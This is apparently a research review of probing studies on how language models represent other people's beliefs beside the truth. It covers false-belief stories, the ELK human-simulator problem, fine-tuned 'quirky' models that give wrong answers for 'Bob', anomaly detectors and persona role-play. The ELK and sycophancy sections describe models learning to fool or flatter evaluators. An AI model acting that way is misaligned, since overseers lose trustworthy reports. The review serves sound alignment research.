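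The last row could result from a stereotype. Suppose the model assumes that raters who didn't finish high school believe whatever they read, when in fact they rate exactly as everyone else does. For other raters, it simulates the right beliefs and recovers the right weights. For this group, its assumption rules out that they noticed the mistakes in the plain wrong answers, so it attributes their rejection of those answers to a preference for polish. Training a separate assistant for this group would then not favor plain right answers over polished wrong ones, even though these raters value correctness as much as anyone else.

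Real simulations will be wrong in milder ways, but there is no general theoretical guarantee that a small error is harmless. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in a model of human behaviour can make the error in the learned reward arbitrarily large if an adversary picks them. Under further assumptions, which they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Assuming that people are nearly rational isn't a safe default either. In the simulated tasks of *Human irrationality* (2021), this assumption, when false, damaged the learned reward far more than people's irrationality did when the learner knew about it.

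## How models store a character's false belief beside the truth

David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes back to serve it, the reader knows that the wine is in the fridge and that David thinks it is in the garage.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave this story and others to 41 language models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. It is a false-belief task, a kind of test psychologists have used since the 1980s to see whether young children understand that other people can be wrong. David is like a rater who has missed something, so the story is a simple version of the problem a belief prompt has to handle. To answer questions about both David and the wine, a language model needs some record of what David believes and some record of what is true.

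### Two probes on the same activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for both records in two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Their stories have much the same plot as the one about the wine. In one, a colleague swaps the oat milk in a barista's pitcher for almond milk. Each story has two versions, one in which the main character sees the change and one in which they don't, and the researchers ended each version with one of two statements. The same design would give four cases for the wine story.

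| Did David see Marta move the wine? | Statement | True according to David | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The wine is in the fridge | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The wine is in the garage | No | No |
| No | The wine is in the fridge | No | Yes |
| No | The wine is in the garage | Yes | No |

A probe that tracks only the facts gets David's belief right in two cases out of four, no better than chance. This makes the test much stricter than a correlation with human ratings, where a judge who is never fooled can still score almost perfectly.

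Zhu and colleagues recorded the activations of every attention head at the end of the statement. For each head, they fitted one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the main character would think it true. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, Mistral's best probe for the facts was 97.8% accurate, and its best probe for the character's belief was 78.3% accurate. For most heads, the belief probe did no better than chance. DeepSeek also represented the facts more clearly than the belief.

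Another probe classified the statements into all four cases at once. Its best accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. The ten best heads for this task all scored at least 77.9%. Every correct four-way classification also gives David's belief correctly, so these heads must allow at least 77.9% accuracy about his belief. Yet none of them is among the ten best heads for David's belief alone, the last of which scored 76.5%. These heads therefore seem to contain information about David's belief that a single linear probe can't fully extract.

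Some algebra suggests why. Let t be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let s be 1 if David saw the move and −1 if he didn't. David's belief is then

b = t × s

If a head carries t and s in separate directions, a four-way probe can tell all four cases apart, but no weighted sum of t and s gets the sign of b right in more than three of them. The best single probe is only slightly above that 75% ceiling, so the evidence that Mistral has one direction for the character's belief is weaker than the evidence that it has the information needed to work the belief out. Zhu and colleagues also found that small neural networks decoded the beliefs more accurately than linear probes did, which fits this explanation. The difference matters for Lang and Forré because their reward probe is linear.

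### Steering towards the character's view

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while the models answered questions about what the characters believed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts a story only if the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions |
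|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from "true in fact" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered as if the character knew what the reader knew. Steering with the direction from the four-way probe doubled its accuracy on false beliefs and nearly doubled the share of stories in which it got both answers right. In DeepSeek, the same method raised accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points but barely changed the share of stories with both answers right. One would expect this if steering mainly made DeepSeek more likely to say that a character was mistaken, whether or not they were.

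The direction fitted to the character's belief had no useful effect in either model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger representation of the facts overpowers it. This is another direction that can be read but has little influence on the answer.

The stories in these experiments state outright whether the character saw the change, so a model could get s from the word "not". But steering along the direction found in Mistral also helped with stories from another collection, including one in which a character simply leaves the cellar before somebody moves a belt. Accuracy on false beliefs in that collection rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while steering in random directions gave 63.3%.

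Later studies extended the probes to other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) fitted separate probes for the character's view and the all-knowing view in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as well as text. Many attention heads from the middle layers onward carried the character's view, and some carried both. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes probing work on several model families. In that work, other people's beliefs are easier to read from larger models and from models trained to follow instructions. The representations of those beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt, while the all-knowing view stays fairly stable.

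This sensitivity to wording is awkward for the belief prompt, because removing a prompt altogether is a larger change than rephrasing it.

### How a model looks up a belief

Probes can show that a belief is readable without showing how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced those steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their stories are simpler than the wine story because they needed to change one element without changing anything else. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Bob doesn't know what is in the cup, but no character has a false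 belief, because nobody moves anything.

If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model reaches "coffee" in four steps.

1. While reading, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first; Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's mark and the cup's mark next to the drink's own mark. This binds the three together.
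3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last position in the prompt, where it will produce the answer. Attention heads match these copies to the ones stored at "coffee" and bring back the drink's mark, which means "second drink".
4. Attention heads match "second drink" to the word "coffee" and bring back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. It resembles noting a book's shelf number and using it later to fetch the book. They suggest that models learn this method because a model processes the story before it reaches the question. Labelling each piece of the story lets the model retrieve whichever piece the question requires.

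The evidence for this account comes from interchange interventions. The researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model followed the proposed steps.

In the original story the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. The other story puts Carla and her cup first and fills the cup with tea, so its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. If the researchers copy the activations at the last position in the prompt from the other story's run into the original run after layer 56 of the model's 80, the original run answers "tea", because that position already holds the word itself. If they copy them anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the original run answers "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the correct answer to neither question. The activations from those layers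 evidently encode "first drink". If the model had simply stored the answer there, the original run would have answered "tea".

Another intervention changed the marks of the characters and containers in the story. This alone had little effect, because the copies at the drinks and the copies used to answer the question both changed, so they still matched. When the researchers also froze the activations at the drinks, only the copies used to answer the question changed, and the model retrieved the other drink.

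The model does a further lookup when one character can watch the other. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates a mark for this relation at that sentence. Later, while processing the question, it uses the mark to retrieve information about Carla. Its answer about what Bob believes is in the cup then changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues think that the retrieved information is Carla's first-or-second mark, but they could not establish this with only two characters.

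To locate the step, they ran the model on a story in which Bob can't see Carla and copied in activations from a version in which he can. Copying only the visibility sentence's activations changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only the question's changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were copied together, as one would expect if a label at the sentence has to match a label at the question.

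If the same account applies to the wine story, the model would bind David, the wine and the garage together, and then Marta, the wine and the fridge. A question about David would retrieve the garage. The evidence is weaker for beliefs that are actually false. Prakash and colleagues tried some of their interventions on stories from the collection Zhu's group used and found similar steps at similar layers, but they describe this evidence as preliminary. They also found that the directions carrying the marks differed substantially between the two sets of stories, although the marks had the same function. So even when a model handles two texts the same way, a probe fitted on one may not work on the other.

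### How often models get it right

Prakash and colleagues chose models that were good at the task and ran their interventions only on questions the model had answered correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right about 95% of the time when neither character could see the other and 92% when the story said who could see whom. Gemma-3-27B was right 53% and 39% of the time. With three characters, none of the models they tried could reliably handle stories that said who could see whom.

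Trott and colleagues measured reliability more broadly, on 41 openly available models from five families. They wrote 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions, and compared the probabilities the model gave to two endings:

log-odds = log P("garage") − log P("fridge")

The sign should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, while 613 people who each completed one story averaged 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with a tenfold increase in model size.

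Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model in which Prakash's group traced the lookups, scored 73.4% on a supplementary test with Trott's stories. Prakash's prompt explained the rules for tracking beliefs and Trott's did not, and more happens in Trott's stories. The mechanism may well be real even if the model doesn't use it every time a person in a text is mistaken.

These figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models, since Trott and colleagues left out closed ones. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly identified 98% of the false beliefs in the collection used by Zhu's group, but its accuracy fell to 53% when it had to infer the belief from what the character did next. This second task is closer to working out what a rater believed from a rating.

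People and most models also answered "garage" more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that people often use "thinks" for claims that are doubtful or false, and that models learn this from text. The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. A model can therefore name the mistaken location partly because of the verb "thinks", even in the version where David watched Marta move the wine. A belief prompt that mentions what raters "think" might similarly lead a model to attribute mistakes to raters who made none.

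A simple control is to ask about Marta, who always knows where the wine is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds this control to similar stories. A model that answers "garage" for both Marta and David isn't tracking who knows what.

### Attributing a belief and adopting it

Suppose David thinks the wine is in the garage, but it is in the fridge. A model that answers correctly about both David's belief and the wine's location attributes a false belief to David, and its activations contain both pieces of information. If the model adopted David's belief, the activations that normally mark a statement as true would do so for "the wine is in the garage". The terms "attribute" and "adopt" don't imply anything about whether the model has beliefs of its own.

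Success on false-belief tasks is evidence that a model attributes beliefs to characters, and the task would be impossible if the false belief replaced the fact. In Mistral, the best probe for the facts was right 97.7% of the time when the character knew the truth and 97.8% of the time when the character was mistaken, so the character's mistake did not make the facts harder to decode. This doesn't fully rule out a shift elsewhere, because the researchers fitted the probe on both kinds of story, and fitting would favour whichever direction tracked the facts in both.

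A model can come closer to adopting someone else's belief in a conversation than in a false-belief story. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on a model's first answers to factual questions, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The paper relates this to an experiment with two cooperating models, where one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a statement was true. In these conversations, the represented content changes along a direction fitted beforehand, whereas a false-belief story can add a second record without changing the first.

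For Lang and Forré's method, that difference decides whether the reward probe can be moved from one set of activations to the other. Zhu and colleagues applied two lists of weights to the same activations x:

⟨x, w_David⟩ ≈ what David believes

⟨x, w_fact⟩ ≈ what is true

The single-map requirement is the reverse, because one list of weights must work on two sets of activations. A belief that the model only attributes to the rater, and stores in a direction like w_David, therefore causes the same problem as the separate direction for the rater's answer described earlier. The probe fits the ratings well but fails once the prompt that mentions the rater is removed. Without that prompt, the direction might even represent the belief of someone else in the text, such as a satisfied user in the conversation being scored.

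Separate directions of this kind also appear outside stories. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the direction that distinguishes falsehoods people believed in a historical figure's era from other falsehoods is nearly at right angles to the truth probe's direction.

The lookback mechanism adds another difficulty. For much of the computation, the last position holds a mark such as "second drink", which means coffee in one story and tea in another, so no fixed weight on that mark can express a liking for coffee. The drink itself arrives only in later layers, in response to a question about it. A belief prompt contains no question about any particular feature, and adding one is hard because the method is meant for cases where nobody has the list of features. The model might therefore never work out the rater's belief, even if it holds all the information needed to do so.

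The order of the text is more favourable to Lang and Forré. In a false-belief story the question comes last, so the model has to keep both David's view and the facts available. The belief prompt comes first, which at least gives the model the chance to read everything that follows from the rater's position. Researchers could use the same stories to test whether it does. They could fit a probe on the versions in which David sees the move, where his belief matches the facts, then apply it unchanged to the versions in which he doesn't, both as written and after an instruction to read the story as David would. If the probe's reading for "the wine is in the garage" stays low after the instruction, the model has at most attributed the belief to him.

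## Models trained to give wrong answers for one named person

In a false-belief story, the model has to work out what the mistaken character thinks. Researchers can instead fine-tune a model to make one person's mistakes. They then know exactly what that person would answer and can look for those answers in the activations. In the main experiment of this kind, a study of eliciting latent knowledge, researchers tried to recover the truth from a model whose answers were wrong, which is almost the opposite of Lang and Forré's aim.

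### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. People watch the forecast and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans would fool them, for example by tampering with the camera. But to forecast what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

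Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "out of the country". A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

Suppose people label three kinds of video, and in the third, a thief has taken the diamond and fed an old recording to the camera.

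| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody came | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | No | Yes | Yes |

Training makes the reporter agree more with the labels. On the third video the direct translator is right and the label is wrong, so training pushes the reporter towards the human simulator. Leaving out such videos doesn't help much, because the two reporters then give the same answers throughout training and the labels fit both equally well. A sharper evaluator might spot the fake and label the video "No", but a simulator of that evaluator would fit the label too, and would fail on the first trick the evaluator misses.

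Something other than the labels would have to break the tie. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on its contest for solutions, discusses giving reporters a bonus if their answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator that looks only at the video would presumably receive a smaller bonus. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more informative about the diamond.

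Lang and Forré need to get both reporters' information from one model. Its activations should carry what a human simulator would report when the belief prompt is present, and the same directions should carry what a direct translator would report when it is absent.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" does. They built 12 datasets of two-choice questions on subjects such as arithmetic, capital cities, science and whether a review is positive. Each dataset has its own rule for Bob's mistakes. For addition problems, Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he accepts 52 + 31 = 93. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, his answer depends on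 whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never".

The researchers fine-tuned eight models separately on each dataset, producing 96 "quirky" models. They used six sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, along with Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, all small and old by current standards. Each quirky model answers for both Alice and Bob, so both sets of answers come from the same weights, as the prompted and unprompted activations would in Lang and Forré's procedure.

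Before the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses about where such a model stores each person's knowledge.

- Context-dependent knowledge: the activations carry a person's answers only when the prompt names that person. There might be a single direction for "the person named here would call this true", or a separate direction for each person that is dormant when the other is named.
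- Context-independent knowledge: both people's answers are readable whoever the prompt names.
- The "chameleon" hypothesis: only the truth, or the answers of some typical person, is present everywhere, and the model adjusts its output to suit the name.

Lang and Forré's method requires a single direction for "the person named here would call this true", since that direction would carry Bob's view in prompts that name Bob and the truth in prompts that name Alice. Such a direction would be a problem for Mallen and colleagues, because nobody could use it to read the truth while the model was answering as Bob.

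### Moving a probe from Alice to Bob

To decide between these hypotheses, the researchers fitted linear probes on prompts that named Alice and applied them unchanged to prompts that named Bob. A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same there. They differ in Bob's prompts, so the researchers could tell which one the probe had learned.

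The score is the AUROC, the share of true-false statement pairs in which the probe rates the true statement higher. Guessing gives 0.5. On statements about which Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that follows the truth rates "52 + 31 = 83" above "52 + 31 = 93" and scores 1, while a probe that follows Bob reverses that order and scores 0.

In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the truth. In later layers the results were less predictable, and some probes instead tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore needed a way to pick a layer without using Bob's prompts. They chose the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on the kind of prompts used to fit the probe.

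They report the results as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a final-layer probe fitted to Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one fitted to the truth in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe, which read the activations once with "true" appended to the prompt and once with "false", recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when it was fitted only on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested on Bob's hardest quarter. On hard questions the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so recovering 75% gives an AUROC of about 0.79, which means the probe still misranks about one in five pairs of a true and a false answer.

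The share also varied between subjects, from 92% for reviews to 40% for science questions. The figures for capital cities and authors are meaningless because the floor and ceiling are nearly equal.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from moving the probe from one person's prompts to the other's. A final-layer probe fitted to the correct answers within Bob's prompts scored 0.862, against 0.867 for one fitted within Alice's, so the correct answers were almost as easy to read from the model's final layer when the prompt named Bob.

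This is unsurprising for addition, because a model can't raise the first digit of the true sum without working out that sum. Bob's rule therefore guarantees that some trace of the truth survives. The language tasks are better evidence, because counting "not" and "never" doesn't require knowing whether one sentence implies another. The best probe recovered 86% of the gap on the implication task.

In an earlier version of the study, which used only addition, Mallen and colleagues tried templates with the name before the sum and after it, which also bears on whether it helps to put a belief prompt before the input. A probe made from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.85 with the name first and 0.84 with the name last. The model therefore still represented the truth when Bob's name came before the sum. The score fell to 0.74 with a mixture of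 13 more varied templates, so the probe did not always transfer well between wordings.

### Whether Bob's answers were readable too

Probes could also detect Bob's mistaken answers in his own prompts. The indirect evidence is the floor, which measures how well a probe fitted to Bob's labels ranks statements by their truth. For subtraction it was 0.37, far enough below 0.5 to show that the probe tended to rank false statements above true ones, as Bob would.

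The reverse transfer is the most informative result for Lang and Forré. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, then applied them unchanged to Alice's prompts, where the model gives correct answers. At the layers the researchers had chosen, the probes did not switch to the correct answers. The researchers take this, together with the probes that kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, as strong evidence for context-independent knowledge.

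This is close to steps three and four of Lang and Forré's procedure, with Bob as the rater. A reward probe that behaved the same way would keep rewarding what the rater approved of after the prompt was removed, so the robot hand in front of the ball would receive full reward.

This finding helps people who distrust a model's answers, because they can fit a probe where the answers are reliable and use it where they are not. But it is a problem for anyone who wants a prompt to replace the truth with a rater's view, since the model's representation of the truth stays in place and the rater's view is represented separately. Lang and Forré mention earlier findings that truth can be readable from a model's internal states while its output is false, and these models are a fairly clear example.

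The later layers leave some room for the belief prompt. A simple account of why they behave differently uses three numbers: t for whether a statement is true, b for whether Bob would call it true, and o for the answer that the model is about to give. In Bob's prompts o = b, and in Alice's o = t. A probe fitted to Bob's labels can put its weight on b, on o or on both, since any weights with w_b + w_o = 1 fit perfectly. In Alice's prompts its output is then

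w_b b + w_o t

If the middle layers haven't yet computed o, the probe has to rely on b and continues to match Bob's answers after Alice replaces him. In later layers it can rely on o, and with w_o = 1 it would follow the truth after that change, as Lang and Forré want. But o is only the answer to the question in the prompt, which anybody could get by asking the model. It contains no information about the other features a rater may care about.

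Mallen and colleagues also checked whether the probes' directions affect the model's answers. They replaced the activations h with their mirror image along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

where μ is the average activation and w is the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. This turns a statement that the probe rates as very true into one that it rates as equally false, and leaves the rest of the activations alone. Directions made from differences between averages changed the answers much more than those from the usual fitting method, logistic regression. In the middle layers, where the truth probes transferred best, the effect was relatively small. The surviving truth might therefore have little influence on what the model says as Bob, although the researchers suggest another explanation, that a change made so early upsets the later layers' calculations.

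### How far Alice and Bob resemble a rater

A belief prompt involves no fine-tuning, so it may affect a model's internal states differently. Training on Bob's answers encouraged the models to develop a separate record of his mistakes, and they had only one other person to represent. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that an ordinary model keeps such a record for everyone at all times, and give the actress Jennifer Aniston as an example. A model prompted to judge like a typical evaluator might therefore have to work out the evaluator's view on the spot. Doing so wouldn't necessarily displace the model's representation of the truth, which largely survived prompts to play historical figures in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, although a truth probe may instead track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

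The fixed names are another weakness. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what their truth probes' readings look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But all of Bob's questions contained "Bob", so the detector could have succeeded by responding to the absence of "Alice".

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 names in place of Alice and 16 in place of Bob, then tested their detectors on names the detectors had not seen. In Mistral 7B, detection did not improve on any task except modular addition, and it often became much worse. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The words "human evaluator" in a belief prompt would probably leave a trace in the activations, as a name does.

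Johnston and colleagues also had trouble training models to make the mistakes. Their models often learned to answer correctly first and only later to treat the Bob-like names differently. On several datasets, including the science questions for Llama 3.1 8B, performance on held-out examples deteriorated before the model had learned to treat the names differently at all. If one crude rule is hard to teach with thousands of labelled examples, one sentence about a typical evaluator may not be enough to make a model reproduce a whole set of human misconceptions. But the sentence has an advantage that the name Bob lacked, because models' training data contains a great deal about how people go wrong.

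### Describing the evaluator during training

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that training on flawed feedback produces a human simulator, a model that learns to satisfy a flawed evaluator. They add a label to each training prompt that describes the evaluator's flaws. After training, they replace it with a description of a better evaluator that did not appear in training. Lang and Forré also change the evaluator's description after fitting their probe, but they apply the same probe to the activations. Evaluation-Conditioned Training uses only the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on which direction in the activations represents the evaluator's view.

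The first experiment is about political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers to political prompts from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these answers. One version was trained without labels, one with labels naming each answer's viewpoint, and one with shuffled labels, to check whether the extra text alone made a difference. At test time the label described an unbiased evaluator. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated both sides equally on 1,350 pairs of opposed requests.

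In the second experiment, a user answers a one-digit addition problem and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether the answer is correct. Half the answers are wrong. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s.

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user's answer is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The user's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gave s as a percentage of 1.5, so it ranged from 33% to 100%. At test time, the label was 0%. The table below shows the results of both experiments as percentages. Harris and colleagues repeated the first experiment with five random starting points and the second with nine.

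| Training | Equal treatment of both sides | Wrong sums approved | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No labels | 49.8 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct labels | 64.8 | 21.6 | 73.8 |

The middle column of figures appears to be a share of all problems, since it and accuracy add up to nearly 100%. If so, the untrained model approved about 95% of the wrong sums, and the model with correct labels approved about 43% on average across nine runs. In six of those runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

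Correct labels helped in both experiments, and the comparison with shuffled labels makes it unlikely that the extra text was responsible. In the political experiment, training on biased answers lowered the model's even-handedness score by 32 points, and correct labels recovered 15 of them. The untrained model scored best on this measure, but it also refused more often. Harris and colleagues call the result directional because the model that judged the answers is closely related to the one that wrote the training answers.

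The addition result required less of the model than it seems to. Rejecting a wrong sum earns more than approving it whenever s is below 1, which was true for half of the training labels. The model therefore had plenty of training in being honest with less suggestible evaluators, and only had to extend that pattern from 33% down to 0%. Without labels, s averages 1, so approving a wrong sum earns the same on average as rejecting it, and training gave the model no incentive to change its habit of agreeing. Harris and colleagues also chose which saved copy of each model to test based on its performance at a label of about 17%, which is within the range they had held out of training.

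They discuss the objection that a model may treat the label as evidence about which real evaluator is scoring it, and so discount a label that describes an evaluator too good to exist. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, a model told that its evaluator can't be fooled might simulate the most careful human it can imagine instead of reporting what it knows, as intended. One-digit sums can't distinguish the two behaviors, because a careful human gets those right too.

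## What models represent as true while playing historical figures

Researchers invented Bob's mistakes, so a model could learn them only through fine-tuning, but the mistaken beliefs of historical figures already appear in models' pretraining data. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play people such as Charles Darwin and used truth probes to check whether the models' activations began to represent those people's false beliefs as true. This is close to the second step of Lang and Forré's procedure, because the researchers prompt the model to be somebody else and measure what changes with a probe fitted beforehand.

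### Two kinds of falsehood

Darwin believed in the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light waves. He would have rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so a probe that tracks only the facts should score them alike. If playing Darwin makes the model represent the world as he saw it, the aether claim should move towards the true statements and the claim about the Sun should stay where it is. Sturgeon and colleagues give an example of each of the four combinations of whether a claim is true and whether the historical figure believed it.

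| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 personas. Ten are real people, including Herodotus, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. Half the statements concern the persona's own field and half concern the general knowledge of the time. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they repeated the central tests on Qwen 3 8B.

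The two kinds of falsehood cover similar topics, but the believed ones are probably more familiar to a model, whoever it is playing. For the believed falsehoods, the researchers asked Claude for superseded theories and common misconceptions. For the rejected ones, they also allowed made-up historical events and plain factual errors. Unlike an event that Claude has just invented, the aether appears in many old books as something real.

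### Getting the model into character

The researchers induced the personas in four ways.

- A persona prompt gave the character's name, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. Darwin's prompt ruled out any knowledge of DNA and told the model never to break character.
- A list of up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts in the first person, without naming the person.
- Fine-tuning used 300 in-character answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The fine-tuned model also received the persona prompt during the tests.
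- Open Character Training, a deeper method, started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description to its own ordinary answers, and then to produce the character's reflections about itself.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. This is known to produce "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. After this training, 6% of Llama's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned.

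To check that Llama had adopted the personas, the researchers asked for the character's name, birthplace, period, occupation and most important person. With the persona prompt, Llama answered in character 100% of the time. Fine-tuning on in-character answers gave 98.4%, and the list of 32 facts gave only 50.4%. These questions are easy, though, and a model can give Darwin's birthplace without sharing any of his opinions. On open-ended questions, a judge model rated from 0 to 100 how well the answers fitted the character. Prompting scored 59.0 and fine-tuning scored 86.8.

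### What moved and what the models defended

Sturgeon and colleagues fitted the truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about simple facts, given to the model as plain text. They then put each historical statement in the user's turn of a conversation and read the activations at its last word or piece of a word. To compare models, they converted the probe's raw score s to a common scale:

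truth score = (s − F) / (T − F)

where F is the average for false statements and T the average for true ones. An average false statement therefore scores 0 and an average true one scores 1.

They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the original model defended the claim. In the other test, they asked the model a further question whose answer depended on whether the claim was true.

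Prompting barely moved the truth scores. The table gives the results for Llama after the three kinds of training.

| Training | Change in truth score | What the change refers to | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | Falsehoods the figure believed | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | Believed falsehoods relative to rejected ones | 62.3% | 70.1% |
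| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | 56% | 82% |

Prompted models defended their claims even less often than models fine-tuned on in-character answers. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the same contrast for false facts that researchers implanted in models. Models given a false fact in a prompt abandoned it under pressure, while models fine-tuned on invented documents about it did not.

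In one exchange, the fine-tuned Darwin asserted that the aether fills all of space, then backed down when challenged and said he was no physicist. This doesn't prove that the model was only pretending, because the real Darwin might have said much the same, and his prompt describes him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't explain why the fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements that their characters accepted and only 14.2% of the false ones, since the characters would have been equally sure of both.

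The table's figures for the three kinds of training come from different statements, so they can't be used to rank the three. The 0.28 is an average over only two kinds of statement, while the 56% covers 13 kinds, including wrong answers about capital cities. The truth score rose by an average of about 0.11 across all 13, close to the 0.124 for character training. The model trained on bad medical advice also defended false claims about harmless subjects at high rates, which the researchers attributed to a general rigidity.

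The figure for character training depends heavily on the scoring method. The 0.124 comes from layer 30, using a truth probe refitted on the trained model. At layer 56, the same method gives 0.201, compared with −0.029 for the model fine-tuned on in-character answers. Using the original probe instead lowers the 0.201 to 0.04, while keeping the original probe's direction but resetting the scale's zero and one points raises it to 0.39. One reason for these differences is that character training rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the original and refitted probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.40.

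This supports the earlier concern about replacing the belief prompt with fine-tuning. Character training probably brought the model's representation of the facts closer to the character's, but it also changed which direction encodes those facts.

Qwen showed the same contrast on a smaller scale. Its believed falsehoods rose by 0.04 after fine-tuning on in-character answers, and it defended 17.3% of them. Character training widened the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods by 0.089 and raised the share Qwen defended to 41.6%.

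### A small selective effect

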